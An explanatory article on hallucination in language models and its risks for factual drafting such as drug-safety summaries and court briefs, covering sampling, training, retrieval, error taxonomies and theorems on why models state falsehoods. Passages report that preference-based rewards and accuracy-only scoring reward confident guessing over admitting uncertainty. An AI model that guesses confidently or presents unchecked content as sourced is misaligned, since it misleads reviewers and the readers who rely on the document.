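# Hallucination in Large Language Models and Its Consequences for Factual Drafting

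## How language models write, and what a factual drafting task demands

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting which small piece of text should come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Some of their output is false, or has no support in the documents the user gave them, yet reads as plausibly as the rest. Researchers call this hallucination and distinguish several types. A hallucination may do little harm in casual conversation, but it matters more in a patient's record, an application to test a new drug on people or a court brief. Errors of this kind in filed documents have already had consequences.

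### Tokens, probabilities and sampling

Before a model can process text, a program called a tokenizer cuts the text into tokens. A token, as Hydari and Iqbal explain in *The Token Not Taken* (2026), may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Each model has a fixed vocabulary of them, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in that vocabulary, and a formula known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

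pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score of token i, and T is the temperature, a setting the operator can change. A low temperature concentrates the probability on the top-scoring tokens, and a high one spreads it out. The decoder picks each token, either by always taking the most probable one (greedy decoding) or by drawing one at random according to the probabilities (sampling). The software appends that token to the text and repeats the computation for the next one.

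Suppose a laboratory report records that a drug took 7 hours to act, and a model summarising the report has so far written "The effect began after". The table below shows scores for the next token, as if only four tokens were possible. The scores come from a worked example by Hydari and Iqbal, in which the candidates were actions for a customer-support system rather than numbers.

| Next token | Score | Probability at T = 0.5 | at T = 1 | at T = 2 |
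|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 2.5 | 86.9% | 63.7% | 45.3% |
| 11 | 1.35 | 8.7% | 20.2% | 25.5% |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.3% | 14.2% | 21.4% |
| 24 | −1.0 | 0.1% | 1.9% | 7.9% |

With T at 1, the draft gets the right number about 64 times in 100. A real model with the report in its input would normally give 7 a much higher probability, but the mechanism is the same. If the model draws 11, it continues with "hours", and the sentence looks like any other. The model then predicts the rest of the text with that 11 in its input, so a later paragraph may well repeat it. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) calculates that if each draw has a 3% chance of producing an implausible token, a 500-token passage will almost certainly contain at least one, and the model conditions on it from then on.

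The standard remedy for implausible tokens is top-p sampling, in which the decoder draws only from the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold, commonly between 0.9 and 0.95. Applied to the T = 1 column, it discards 24 but keeps 11 and 8, which are needed along with 7 to reach the threshold. The method is good at removing implausible tokens, but it can keep a wrong number of hours if that number is plausible.

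Greedy decoding would give 7 every time here, but only because 7 has the highest score. If the model had scored 11 highest, greedy decoding would have produced 11 in every run, and a user who ran the draft twice to check it would have got the same number both times.

Some model families split numbers into single digits, while others have a separate token for every string of one, two or three digits (Dutulescu, Ruseti and Dascalu, 2026, *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models*). In either case the token is a label, and nothing in the label for 153 places it next to 154. Any sense of size a model has comes indirectly, from the contexts in which numbers appear in text.

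How a model splits a number into tokens can greatly affect its accuracy. Singh and Strouse (2024), in *Tokenization counts*, tested two OpenAI models from March 2023 on adding seven- to nine-digit numbers. These models split long numbers into groups of three digits from the left, so 8302080 becomes 830, 208 and 0. Commas make them split it as a person would, into 8, 302 and 080. Adding commas raised accuracy from 75.6% to 97.8% for GPT-3.5 and from 84.4% to 98.9% for GPT-4. Other separators, such as #, worked about as well, which suggests that the improvement came from the split rather than the familiarity of commas. Without separators, GPT-3.5 got only about 8% right when the sum had more digits than either number being added. Nearly all of its wrong answers had the first three digits correct and the fourth wrong, where the second token begins. These are old models, and the gap was already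 narrower in the larger one. Copying a number is also much easier than adding two, so the results don't indicate how often a draft misquotes its source. They do show that a model produces a long number in pieces and can get one piece wrong even when the neighbouring pieces are right.

### Where the scores come from

The scores depend on the model's parameters, billions of internal numbers that developers set by training. In the first stage, pretraining, developers run the model over a huge body of text, mostly from the web, and adjust the parameters so that the token that came next at each point gets a higher probability. In symbols, they minimise −Σ log P(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), the surprise at each token xₜ given the tokens before it, summed over the text. The model learns grammar, reasoning patterns and a great many facts this way, but the formula has no term for truth, so false sentences in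 the training text count the same as true ones. The result is a program for continuing text. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from Llama 3.1 405B Base, a model straight from pretraining. Given the opening of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it supplied George W. Bush, then continued with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and an international convention on plant varieties.

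Supervised fine-tuning turns a pretrained model into one that answers questions. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2024) describes pretrained models as completion machines, whose objective doesn't match what a user wants. Developers therefore assemble pairs of an instruction and a good response, and continue training on them with the same next-token objective. The model still learns to imitate text token by token, but from carefully chosen examples, and it becomes much more likely to respond to a request in the expected format.

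Learning from human feedback works on whole responses. Developers have the model write several responses to the same request, and people say which they prefer. A second model, the reward model, learns from these comparisons to predict which response people would like better. The developers then adjust the language model to earn higher predicted rewards, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. OpenAI's InstructGPT established this method in 2022, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that companies repeat the process with fresh comparisons and updated reward models. Lambert calls the reward a proxy at best. In factual work, for example, people comparing two summaries can prefer the clearer one without opening the source, in which case a wrong dose doesn't count against the response.

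Post-training is all the training that follows pretraining. Its newest part is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which the reward comes from checking the answer, as in mathematics, instead of from predicting what people would prefer. This method has driven much of the recent progress in reasoning, but a summary of sixty laboratory reports has no single correct answer to check it against. By the end of post-training, a model responds very differently than it did after pretraining. When asked the same question about 2006, the fully trained Tülu 3 405B named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

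### What a model remembers and what it reads

A language model may get the name of a president in 2006 from its parameters, because the training text mentioned it many times, or from its input, because the user pasted in a page that mentions it. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, call the store in the parameters parametric memory and contrast it with an outside collection of text that a person can open, inspect and correct.

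Lewis and colleagues introduced retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, which now means fetching relevant documents and placing them in the model's input before it writes. For the original system, they split Wikipedia into 21 million passages of about 100 words and turned each into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its content. For each question, a retriever found the passages whose vectors best matched the question's vector. The system added those passages to the question, and a language model wrote the answer from the combined text. In one test, people compared 452 pairs of quiz questions, with one question in each pair written by this system and the other by the same kind of model without retrieval. They judged the retrieval version more factual in 42.7% of cases and the plain version in 7.1%.

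RAG is still the usual way to have a model answer from material outside its training data, although it requires extra storage and computation. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) tries to reduce both by training previously retrieved knowledge into a parametric memory, so that the model can answer without the lookup. This may work well for quick answers, but it seems poorly suited to a document that somebody has to check, because a reviewer can't read knowledge stored in parameters the way they can read a retrieved passage.

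A language model can still draw on its memory when it is given a document. On one set of questions, Lewis and colleagues found that their system gave the right answer 11.8% of the time even when none of the passages it had retrieved contained that answer. When the system generated the title *The Sun Also Rises*, it relied on a particular passage to begin the title, but after that no single passage mattered much because the parameters were enough to complete it. This ability is useful in a quiz but hazardous when summarizing a particular set of reports, because sentences from memory and sentences from the reports look alike in the draft. A remembered sentence may be true of most drugs but wrong about the one in the reports.

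### The parts of a factual drafting task

Factual drafting means writing a document whose statements must match identified source documents or established facts. A reviewer compares the draft with the sources, and a reader relies on the finished text without seeing the sources.

In *Human-AI Collaboration Increases Efficiency in Regulatory Writing*, Eser, Gozin and colleagues (2025) tested a model on a task of this kind. They work for the drug company Takeda and for Weave, which sells drafting software. Weave's system, AutoIND, summarized laboratory and animal study reports on two drugs, with 61 reports (18,870 pages) for one and 58 reports (11,425 pages) for the other. It drafted the summaries in 3.7 and 2.6 hours, compared with the company's rough estimate of 100 hours each for human writers, and an experienced regulatory writer reviewed the drafts. Such summaries normally go to the US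 Food and Drug Administration (FDA), though these test drafts never did. At a page a minute, a reviewer would need more than 300 hours to read the larger set of reports once, three times the estimate for writing its summaries by hand.

Other documents fit the same pattern. A clinical note is a clinician's record of what they found, concluded and did when they saw a patient. The note can also be a source, as in *Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries*, where reviewers compared model-written summaries of 100 emergency visits with the original notes. A clinical study report is the full account of a single study of a drug or other treatment in patients, including the clinical description, statistics and analyses. An Investigational New Drug (IND) application is the file that a drug's sponsor, usually its manufacturer, submits to the FDA before testing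 the drug on people in the United States. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit, in its guide *Briefs*, defines a court brief as a written document that explains a party's legal and factual arguments.

A reader's trust in a document can have serious consequences. According to FDA's *Investigational New Drug (IND) Application*, a sponsor must wait 30 days after submitting an IND before it starts a trial, which gives the agency time to review whether the trial would expose people to unreasonable risk. The evidence at that point comes largely from animals and laboratory tests. The Ninth Circuit tells litigants that the brief is what the court will read to decide the case.

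With effort, these readers can often check the sources. For each toxicology study that mainly supports the safety of a trial, FDA's *IND Applications for Clinical Investigations* calls for a full tabulation of the data, down to the laboratory results of each animal. ICH's *Structure and Content of Clinical Study Reports* (1996), a guideline that regulators in Europe, Japan and the United States share, recommends including enough data on individual patients for an authority to repeat the critical analyses. Briefs must cite the court record. But checking takes time, and people tend to spend it on statements that seem doubtful. A hallucination reads like the text around it, so readers may not think to check it, and most of the work of catching it falls to the reviewer.

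### Mis-stated values, fabricated values and omissions

A misstated value is a number, unit, date or direction of change that the draft reproduces wrongly from the source. In the AutoIND drafts, Eser and colleagues found an onset time of 11 hours where the source had 7, and an increase where the source had a decrease.

A fabricated value is a number or other specific detail with no basis in the source. For example, AutoIND's drafts included a NOAEL ("no observed adverse effect level") for in vitro studies, which are done in laboratory glassware. A NOAEL is the highest dose in an animal study at which the researchers saw no harmful effect, so a study without animals cannot have one.

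An omission is required content that is in the source but missing from the draft, such as the number of animals in each group or the results of the control group. It isn't strictly a hallucination, because the model has written nothing that could be false, but it can still mislead. A draft might leave out a warning that a patient must not take a certain drug, and *Large language models in healthcare*, a 2026 review, concludes that omitting safety-critical information of this sort may be as harmful as making something up.

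The three errors require different checks. A reviewer can catch the 11 hours by finding one page and comparing two numbers. A fabricated value has no source page, and the reviewer can be sure of that only after looking everywhere the value might have appeared. An omission leaves no sentence to check, so the reviewer has to start from the sources, or from a list of what the document must contain, and then check the draft. A reviewer who works through the draft line by line, comparing each number with its source, will catch most mis-stated values but may miss every omission.

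Researchers classify these errors differently, which affects any comparison of error rates. The emergency department study counted inaccuracies, hallucinations and omissions separately. *Impact of Detailed Versus Generic Instructions on Fine-Tuned Language Models*, a study of discharge instructions for patients, defines a hallucination as clinical information that the reference text neither contains nor implies. *Trial Files*, which covers model-written summaries of clinical trials, applies the word to any fabricated, incorrect or unsupported statement. An 11 in place of a 7 is a hallucination under the *Trial Files* definition but would most naturally count as an inaccuracy in the emergency department study, so two careful audits of the same draft could report quite different hallucination rates.

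## The types of hallucination in the 2024 survey by Huang and colleagues

Many later papers either use the scheme in Huang and colleagues' 2024 survey to classify errors or criticize it. The survey also catalogues causes and detection methods, but the types come first because an auditor must define errors before counting them. The scheme replaced a simpler division that researchers still use.

### Intrinsic and extrinsic errors

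*Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (Ji, Lee and colleagues, 2022) traces the word "hallucination" to computer vision, where it first had a positive sense and described software usefully filling in the missing part of a photograph. According to *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025), language researchers first used the word for erroneous machine translations that had nothing to do with the original sentence.

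Ji and colleagues define hallucination as generated text that makes no sense or is unfaithful to its source. Intrinsic hallucinations contradict the source, as when an article reports that the FDA approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019 and the summary gives 2021. Extrinsic hallucinations are statements that the source neither supports nor contradicts, as when the summary adds that China has started clinical trials of a COVID-19 vaccine and the article doesn't mention China.

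In another of their examples, a table of basketball results lists Houston with 18 wins and 5 losses. A write-up that gives the record as 18-4 contains an intrinsic error. If it adds that Houston has won two straight games, that claim is extrinsic, because the table doesn't include that information. The older division is already useful to anyone who drafts from source documents, because it separates misstated values from fabricated ones.

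An extrinsic statement can be true. China may well have started its trials, and Ji and colleagues accept that such additions can give readers helpful background. How much outside material people tolerate depends on the task. They accept some from a chatbot to keep a conversation going, but very little in a summary.

This division needs a source, but a user who asks a chatbot who invented the telephone supplies no document for the answer to contradict. In 2022 Ji and colleagues found no standard definition of hallucination for question answering, where researchers mostly treated world knowledge as the source. Huang and colleagues thought the older categories were too closely tied to particular tasks, such as summarization, to suit models that people use for almost anything. They also observed that these models' hallucinations mostly concern facts about the world, and that users expect a model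 to do what they ask, which the older division didn't cover.

Huang and colleagues judged output by two standards, factuality and faithfulness. A factuality hallucination conflicts with real-world facts or cannot be verified against them. A faithfulness hallucination departs from the user's instruction or the supplied text, or contradicts itself. Ji and colleagues had used both terms, but they defined hallucination as the opposite of faithfulness and treated factuality as a separate question. Huang and colleagues counted both kinds of failure as hallucination, and much of the later disagreement is about whether they should have.

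### Seven errors in one invented study

The survey divides factuality hallucinations into factual contradictions, which conflict with reliable information, and factual fabrications, which can't be checked against any reliable information. Its example of a fabrication is a claim that building the Eiffel Tower led to the extinction of the Parisian tiger, an animal that never existed. The survey divides faithfulness hallucinations by whether the output fails to match the instruction, the supplied text or the rest of the output.

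Suppose a laboratory gave rats a new drug for four weeks, at 5, 15 or 50 mg per kilogram of body weight a day. The rats given 50 mg/kg had liver damage and the others had no harmful effects, so the NOAEL was 15 mg/kg a day. A user gives a model the study report and asks for a short summary, with every dose in mg/kg a day. The table compares the types by showing one faulty sentence for each. The last column assumes that the report doesn't mention regulators or rabbits, define a NOAEL, or discuss safety in people.

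| Type in the survey | Definition | Faulty sentence in the draft | Older division |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual contradiction: entity error | Names the wrong person, place or thing | "The US Department of Agriculture reviews such studies before a drug's first trial in people." | Extrinsic |
| Factual contradiction: relation error | Gives a wrong relation between things | "A NOAEL is the lowest dose that causes a harmful effect." | Extrinsic |
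| Factual fabrication: unverifiable claim | No available source can confirm it | "An unpublished study in rabbits also found a NOAEL of 15 mg/kg a day." | Extrinsic |
| Factual fabrication: overclaim | Claims more than the evidence or general opinion supports | "The study proves that the drug is safe for people." | Extrinsic |
| Instruction inconsistency | Departs from what the user asked for | "The highest dose was 50,000 micrograms/kg a day." | Not a hallucination |
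| Context inconsistency | Conflicts with the text the user supplied | "The NOAEL was 50 mg/kg a day." | Intrinsic |
| Logical inconsistency | Contradicts itself, or draws a conclusion its own reasoning doesn't support | "Only the 50 mg/kg dose caused harm, so the NOAEL was 5 mg/kg a day." | Intrinsic |

All four factuality errors are extrinsic under the older division, but some would take a reviewer much more work to check than others. Anyone can look up which agency reviews drug trials, while checking the rabbit study could take days of correspondence with the laboratory.

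The sentence about micrograms matches the report and is true, since 50 mg is 50,000 micrograms. It still counts as a hallucination under the survey's definition, because the user asked for milligrams. Few people would use the word that way in conversation, but the fault is worth catching because a reader who expects milligrams and misses the unit will misread the amount by a factor of a thousand.

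"The NOAEL was 50" is probably the most dangerous sentence in the table, because it presents a dose that damaged the rats' livers as harmless. It also looks the most ordinary. Yet a count by family treats it the same as the micrograms error, with each counted as one faithfulness hallucination. *The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) makes a similar but broader criticism, that existing taxonomies compare the text with some reference and leave out the reader, although the harm depends on whether the reader notices the error or acts on it.

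### Where the types overlap, and what they leave out

The sentence about a NOAEL of 50 counted as a context inconsistency because the user had supplied the report. But it also contradicts a fact about the world, since the laboratory found 15. If the model had written the same sentence with no report in its input, it would be a factual contradiction. With the report, both labels fit, and two careful annotators could choose differently without either being wrong. The sentence about a NOAEL of 5 also fits more than one label, because it contradicts both itself and the report.

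The distinction between entity and relation errors is no clearer, because the survey's example of each names the wrong person as an inventor. In these examples, a model makes an entity error when it credits Thomas Edison with inventing the telephone, and a relation error when it credits him with inventing the light bulb, since he improved existing designs.

Numerical errors are even harder to classify. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *The Dawn After the Dark*, sort factuality errors into six types, four of which match the survey's. They class a wrong date as an entity error, as when a model said the Nokia 3510 phone was announced in October 2002 instead of March 2002. They class a wrong comparison of quantities as a relation error, as when a model said the human body contains more calcium than oxygen. A wrong dose could be either type, because the number could be treated as a wrong entity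 or as having the wrong relation to the drug.

*FG-PRM* (2024), which deals with mathematical reasoning, adds a class for calculation errors. That class wouldn't cover the NOAEL error, because the task required no calculation. The model picked the wrong number from the report. A program that checked only whether each number in the draft occurs somewhere in the report would miss the error, since 50 was one of the doses.

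A draft can also use a correct number in a false sentence. In an example by Liu and colleagues, an article reports quarterly revenue of $2.1 billion, below the $2.3 billion that analysts expected, but the summary states that the company exceeded expectations with revenue of $2.1 billion. The survey has no class for wrong values, wrong units, wrong dates or reversed directions, though it would make sense to count them separately in factual drafting because they call for different checks.

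The survey also contains a small numerical slip. Its November 2024 version illustrates logical inconsistency with a model solving 2x + 3 = 11. The table gives the model's final answer as x = 3, which is wrong, but the accompanying text gives the inconsistent answer as x = 4, which is correct. If the table is the source, the text has a context inconsistency. As a statement about the equation, the text is a factual contradiction, and because the table and text are in the same paper, the mismatch could also be a logical inconsistency. The slip does no harm there, but it shows how easily a wrong digit can get past people who are thinking about this kind of error.

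Huang and colleagues' types don't cover omissions. Suppose the model writes only, "The drug caused no harmful effects at 5 or 15 mg/kg a day." The sentence is true, agrees with the report and uses the right unit, so an auditor who applied the types strictly would pass it, even though it leaves out the rats' livers. Li, Chen and colleagues did have a class for incompleteness, which covered a model that listed eight book titles when the user asked for ten. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Siren's Song in the AI Ocean*, treat incompleteness as a separate problem from hallucination, and give the example of an answer with only two of the four steps for changing a tire. Cossio (2025), in *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models*, says an intrinsic hallucination can include leaving out crucial details of a document.

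A true statement that is absent from the source is hard to classify for a different reason. Suppose the draft adds that many drugs enlarge the liver in rats at high doses, which is true but isn't in the report. Under the older division, this is clearly extrinsic. Under the survey's scheme, it isn't a factuality hallucination, because anyone can verify it. It is a context inconsistency only if adding to a text, and not just contradicting it, counts as being unfaithful to it. Zhang and colleagues do count additions. They gave a model several paragraphs about Steve Jobs and asked which temple in Japan his mentor had returned to. The model named a temple that wasn't in the paragraphs, and Zhang and colleagues called this a clear conflict with the input.

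The user's wording can settle both problems. If the user asked the model to use only the report, the remark about other drugs is an instruction inconsistency. If the user asked for every harmful effect, leaving out the effect on the livers is one too. Stating such requirements in the request is good practice, but it is odd for a taxonomy to classify the same sentence in the same draft differently depending on the prompt.

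An answer can be factually correct but unfaithful to the source. In an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), the user's text gives 2001 as the year Google was founded, and the model answers 1998, the correct year. The paper objects that the survey's split between factuality and faithfulness confuses where an error comes from, such as a misread input or a gap in knowledge, with the standard for judging it. In a factual draft, the silent correction is still a fault, because a reader will assume that 1998 came from the cited document and the reviewer loses the chance to find the document's mistake.

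### Rival taxonomies of 2025 and 2026

*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) proposes removing factuality from the definition of hallucination. It keeps the terms "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" from the 2022 survey, whose lead author was Ji. Intrinsic still refers to the input, but extrinsic now means inconsistent with the model's training data rather than unverifiable from a source document.

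Huang and colleagues give two examples about the Olympics. In the first, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 answers, late in 2024, that the latest Summer Games were in Tokyo. The answer is false, because Paris had hosted the Games since, but it isn't a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. In the second, a document says the 2024 Games took place on Mars, and the user asks where they took place according to the document. The model answers Paris, which is true but is a hallucination because it contradicts the document.

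*HalluLens* mainly argues that the two failures need different remedies. Declining to answer prevents a hallucination but adds no knowledge, whereas supplying newer documents makes an outdated model more factual. It adds that people may dispute the facts, while a developer can define hallucination by what the model had access to. This separation seems sensible for *HalluLens*, which is a benchmark, a standard set of test questions. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) adopts the same separation and notes that differences in results across benchmarks partly reflect differences in their definitions.

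It is less useful to someone reviewing a draft, who usually can't inspect the training data. Bang and colleagues themselves have to assume that the data included Wikipedia, and they use things that don't exist to test what lies outside it. A doctor who relies on an outdated dose is also no better off if the model reproduced it accurately from its training data.

Other taxonomies add classes. In *Loki's Dance of Illusions*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) add logical inconsistency as a third family alongside factuality and faithfulness. They also describe a "procedural hallucination", in which every statement is true but the model reached it by faulty reasoning or without any basis in its training data. A reviewer who sees only the finished draft cannot detect this. Cossio keeps both the intrinsic/extrinsic and the factuality/faithfulness schemes and adds, among others, temporal disorientation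 and ethical violations. A 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence hallucinations in large language models for medical education and healthcare*, lists citation hallucinations as a separate category, one that would suit court briefs well.

In 2023, Zhang and colleagues divided hallucinations into input-conflicting, context-conflicting and fact-conflicting. These terms are easy to confuse with those of Huang and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues call a hallucination context-conflicting when it contradicts something the model itself wrote earlier. Huang and colleagues use "context inconsistency" for output that contradicts what the user supplied, which Zhang and colleagues call input-conflicting. The false NOAEL of 50 is therefore a context error in only one of the two schemes.

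Liu and colleagues take a different approach. Instead of adding types, they ask evaluators to state what they are judging the output against. An evaluator first specifies a reference world, which may be a document, a database or the facts of the real world. Then come the part of it that is relevant to the task and a policy for conflicts, such as "the document overrides general knowledge". These choices determine whether each atomic claim, a single checkable statement, is true, false or unknown. An output y, written in response to an input x, hallucinates if

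∃ c ∈ C(y) such that T(x, c) = false

where C(y) is the set of atomic claims in y and T is the function that assigns a truth status to each.

For the rat study, the report would be the reference world and would override everything else, so "The NOAEL was 50" is false. The claim about the rabbit study is unknown, because nothing in the report contradicts it. Only false claims count as hallucinations, so a fabricated value could go uncounted. The evaluator can prevent that by adding a rule that the report is complete and any claim with no basis in it counts as false. Liu and colleagues treat the source as complete in their own summarization example. Of the later proposals, theirs seems the best suited to factual drafting, because it makes an auditor write down such rules before counting.

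The table shows how the schemes classify three faults in the rat summary.

| Scheme | "The NOAEL was 50" | True remark about other drugs, absent from the report | Liver damage left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Intrinsic | Extrinsic | No class |
| Huang and colleagues | Context inconsistency | Unclear | No class |
| Bang and colleagues | Intrinsic | Intrinsic | No class |
| Zhang and colleagues | Input-conflicting | Input-conflicting | Incompleteness, not a hallucination |
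| Cossio | Intrinsic | Unclear | Intrinsic |
| Liu and colleagues | Hallucination | Depends on the evaluator's rules | Not a hallucination |

They all catch the false NOAEL, but only Cossio counts the missing liver damage as a hallucination.

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, classify a model's wrong answers by how it responds when asked again. They reserve "hallucination" for confident errors, so a model that says it doesn't know hasn't hallucinated. They then rephrase the question and vary the instructions and sampling settings. If any version gets the right answer, they call the original error a "semantic illusion". If every version gets a confident wrong answer, they call it a "confabulation". They tested 30 paraphrases per question and found that about ten gave nearly the same labels as all 30. More paraphrases can turn a confabulation into a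 semantic illusion but never the reverse, so the count of confabulations is an upper limit.

The distinction matters because errors that disappear on rephrasing are much easier to fix. But it would be hard to apply to a draft. The test requires someone who already knows the right answer, and Kim and colleagues designed it for knowledge stored in the model, whereas the NOAEL of 15 is in the text the model was given. Their requirement of confidence is easier to apply. A draft that reads "NOAEL unclear, please check" is inadequate, but it shows the reviewer where to look.

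Researchers seem to agree with that requirement more often than they follow it. Kim and colleagues examined 91 papers with "hallucination" in the title from five leading conferences, and 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 said researchers should distinguish hallucination from expressed uncertainty, but only four said their own work had done so.

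### The dispute over the word

In psychology, a hallucination is a perception of something that isn't there. Ji and colleagues justify borrowing the term by arguing that such a perception feels real, much as hallucinated text seems to rest on a real source and is hard to tell from other text. The analogy fits the rabbit study fairly well, but it fits the NOAEL of 50 less well because the model had a real report in its input and reproduced it wrongly.

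Some doctors also object to the term because they think it can stigmatize people who experience hallucinations. Hatem, Simmons and Thornton (2023) argue this in *A Call to Address AI "Hallucinations"* and propose "AI misinformation" instead. *AI Hallucinations* (2024), a review of published definitions, also reports a concern that the word gives software human characteristics. It suggests "fact fabrication" among other replacements. About 40% of the researchers in an earlier study that Kim and colleagues cite preferred "fabrication". But "fabrication" already has a narrower meaning in Huang and colleagues' scheme, and it suggests invention, which doesn't describe a number copied from the wrong line.

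The main rival to the term "hallucination" is "confabulation", the clinical term for false accounts that patients give to fill gaps in memory, with no intention to deceive. Smith, Greaves and Panch (2023), in *Hallucination or Confabulation?*, argue that more precise metaphors would help both researchers and the public understand these systems. Confabulation seems the better metaphor for a model answering from its parameters, because it involves memory rather than the senses and captures the fluent way a model fills a gap. Neither metaphor should be relied on much as an explanation, though. *Does ChatGPT need a psychiatrist?*, a psychiatry paper, finds that models' errors resemble both clinical conditions only superficially.

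Researchers have already given "confabulation" several technical meanings. *On Hallucinations in Artificial Intelligence–Generated Content for Nuclear Medicine Imaging* describes one from work by Farquhar and colleagues, in which a confabulation is wrong and arbitrary output that changes between identical requests because of something irrelevant, such as the random seed. Kim and colleagues use the word in nearly the opposite sense, for an error that persists through every rephrasing and setting. *ReFACT* (2025), a benchmark of scientific errors, uses it for fluent, plausible text with subtle factual mistakes, whether or not they recur.

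If a model gives the NOAEL as 50 in one run and 15 in the next, Farquhar and colleagues would call the error a confabulation, while Kim and colleagues would call it a semantic illusion. If it gives 50 every time, however the user phrases the request, Kim and colleagues would call the error a confabulation, but Farquhar and colleagues would not. "Hallucination" is vaguer, but readers know roughly what to expect when they see it.

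## Mathematical arguments about why models state falsehoods

Researchers who try to prove that language models must state falsehoods usually treat all hallucinations as a single category of error. The best-known argument comes from Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, who published it in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) and revised it for the journal *Nature* in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). Three of the 2025 paper's four authors worked at OpenAI, and the fourth, Santosh Vempala, worked at Georgia Tech. They argue that pretraining leads to errors even if the training text contains none, and that the usual way of scoring models then rewards guessing.

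### The Is-It-Valid problem

Kalai and colleagues divide a finite set of plausible texts, which excludes gibberish, into valid texts (V) and errors (E). A text with even one falsehood is an error, while "I don't know" is valid. They assume the training text contains no errors. Real training text contains many, so they expect real models to do worse than their theorem requires.

A model's error rate is the probability that a text it writes belongs to E. To find a lower limit for this rate, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with a second task, which they call Is-It-Valid. A classifier receives a mixture of texts, half drawn from the same source as the training text and half picked at random from E, and has to label each one "valid" or "error". Any language model can serve as the classifier, because it assigns a probability to every text. If that probability is above 1/|E|, where |E| is the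 number of possible errors, the label is "valid". Otherwise it is "error". The theorem is

error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

The misclassification rate is the fraction of the mixture that gets the wrong label, |V| is the number of valid texts, and δ measures how badly calibrated the model is.

The factor of 2 comes from the half-and-half mixture. Each error that the model labels as valid makes up 1/(2|E|) of the mixture, so it adds that much to the misclassification rate. The model generates that same error with a probability above 1/|E|, so it adds at least twice as much to the error rate.

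The model can also label valid texts as errors. Suppose the mislabeled texts make up 30% of the training source, and therefore 15% of the mixture. If δ is zero, the model also gives 30% of its probability to texts below the threshold. Nearly all of that 30% goes to errors, because there are at most |V| valid texts below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|.

The theorem's lower limit can be very close to the actual error rate. Suppose the only plausible texts are the 365 statements of one person's birthday, and the model has no information about which is correct. It gives each a probability of 1/365, just below the threshold of 1/364, so it labels all of them as errors and misclassifies half the mixture. No text is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The minimum error rate under the theorem is therefore 1 − 1/364, or 99.725%. The actual rate is 364/365, or 99.726%.

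### Why pretraining makes models calibrated

A model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the events happen. When a calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain, it rains about 30% of the time. Kalai and colleagues need only a weak version of calibration. Their δ is the difference between the share of texts above the threshold in the training source and the share of such texts in the model's output.

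Pretraining tends to make δ small because it minimizes the model's average surprise at the training text. Suppose texts above the threshold make up 70% of the training source but 80% of the model's output. Scaling their probabilities down and the others up would reduce the average surprise, so further training could easily improve the model. Kalai and colleagues show that δ is exactly the slope of the average surprise with respect to this scaling, so δ is zero when training reaches a minimum. The argument assumes that the model is flexible enough to make this adjustment, which seems safe for a large model.

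The evidence from real models is supportive but indirect. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning. That test covered the probabilities of four answer letters, not of whole texts.

A badly calibrated model can avoid the errors the theorem predicts. For example, a model that answers "I don't know" to everything never makes an error. If that answer makes up 1% of the training source and 100% of the output, δ is 0.99 and the theorem guarantees nothing. Such a model would be very bad at predicting text, which is the purpose of pretraining. Kalai and colleagues therefore apply this part of their argument to base models, meaning models straight from pretraining, and expect a good post-trained model to be poorly calibrated in their sense.

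### Facts that appear once

The theorem shows that a high misclassification rate leads to a high error rate, but not which facts are hard to classify. A model can learn spelling from examples because spelling follows patterns, but it can only guess a birthday it has never seen because birthdays follow no pattern.

Kalai and Vempala (2024) had already proved, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate*, that a calibrated model produces falsehoods about such arbitrary facts at a rate close to the fraction of facts that appear exactly once in its training text. Their example is a sentence about a woman who had a tuna sandwich at a particular restaurant last Tuesday because the reviews were good. Suggesting "sandwich" after "tuna" is useful in a phone keyboard, but a model that writes whole sentences of this kind will nearly always be making them up. The 2025 paper extended the result to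 models that receive questions and can abstain by saying "I don't know" or leaving a field blank.

An estimate that goes back to Alan Turing links facts seen once to the error rate. If we collect 1,000 random mentions of people's birthdays and then one more, each of the 1,001 mentions is equally likely to have come last. The chance that the last one concerns somebody new therefore equals, on average, the fraction of mentions whose person appears only once. If that fraction is 20%, about 20% of future mentions will concern people whose birthdays the model has never seen.

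A calibrated model answers questions about those people as often as the training text would, and each answer has a 1 in 365 chance of being right. It therefore gets about 19.9% (20% × 364/365) of all birthday questions wrong. Kalai and colleagues round this to 20%, stating that if 20% of birthday facts appear once in training, a base model should err on at least 20% of birthday facts.

The number of birthdays that appeared once in the training data indicates how much is missing from it, but those birthdays aren't necessarily the ones a model gets wrong. A model could memorize all of them and still make the same number of errors, all about people who never appeared.

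The full version of the bound, which holds with a probability of at least 99%, is

error rate ≥ s − 2/m − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

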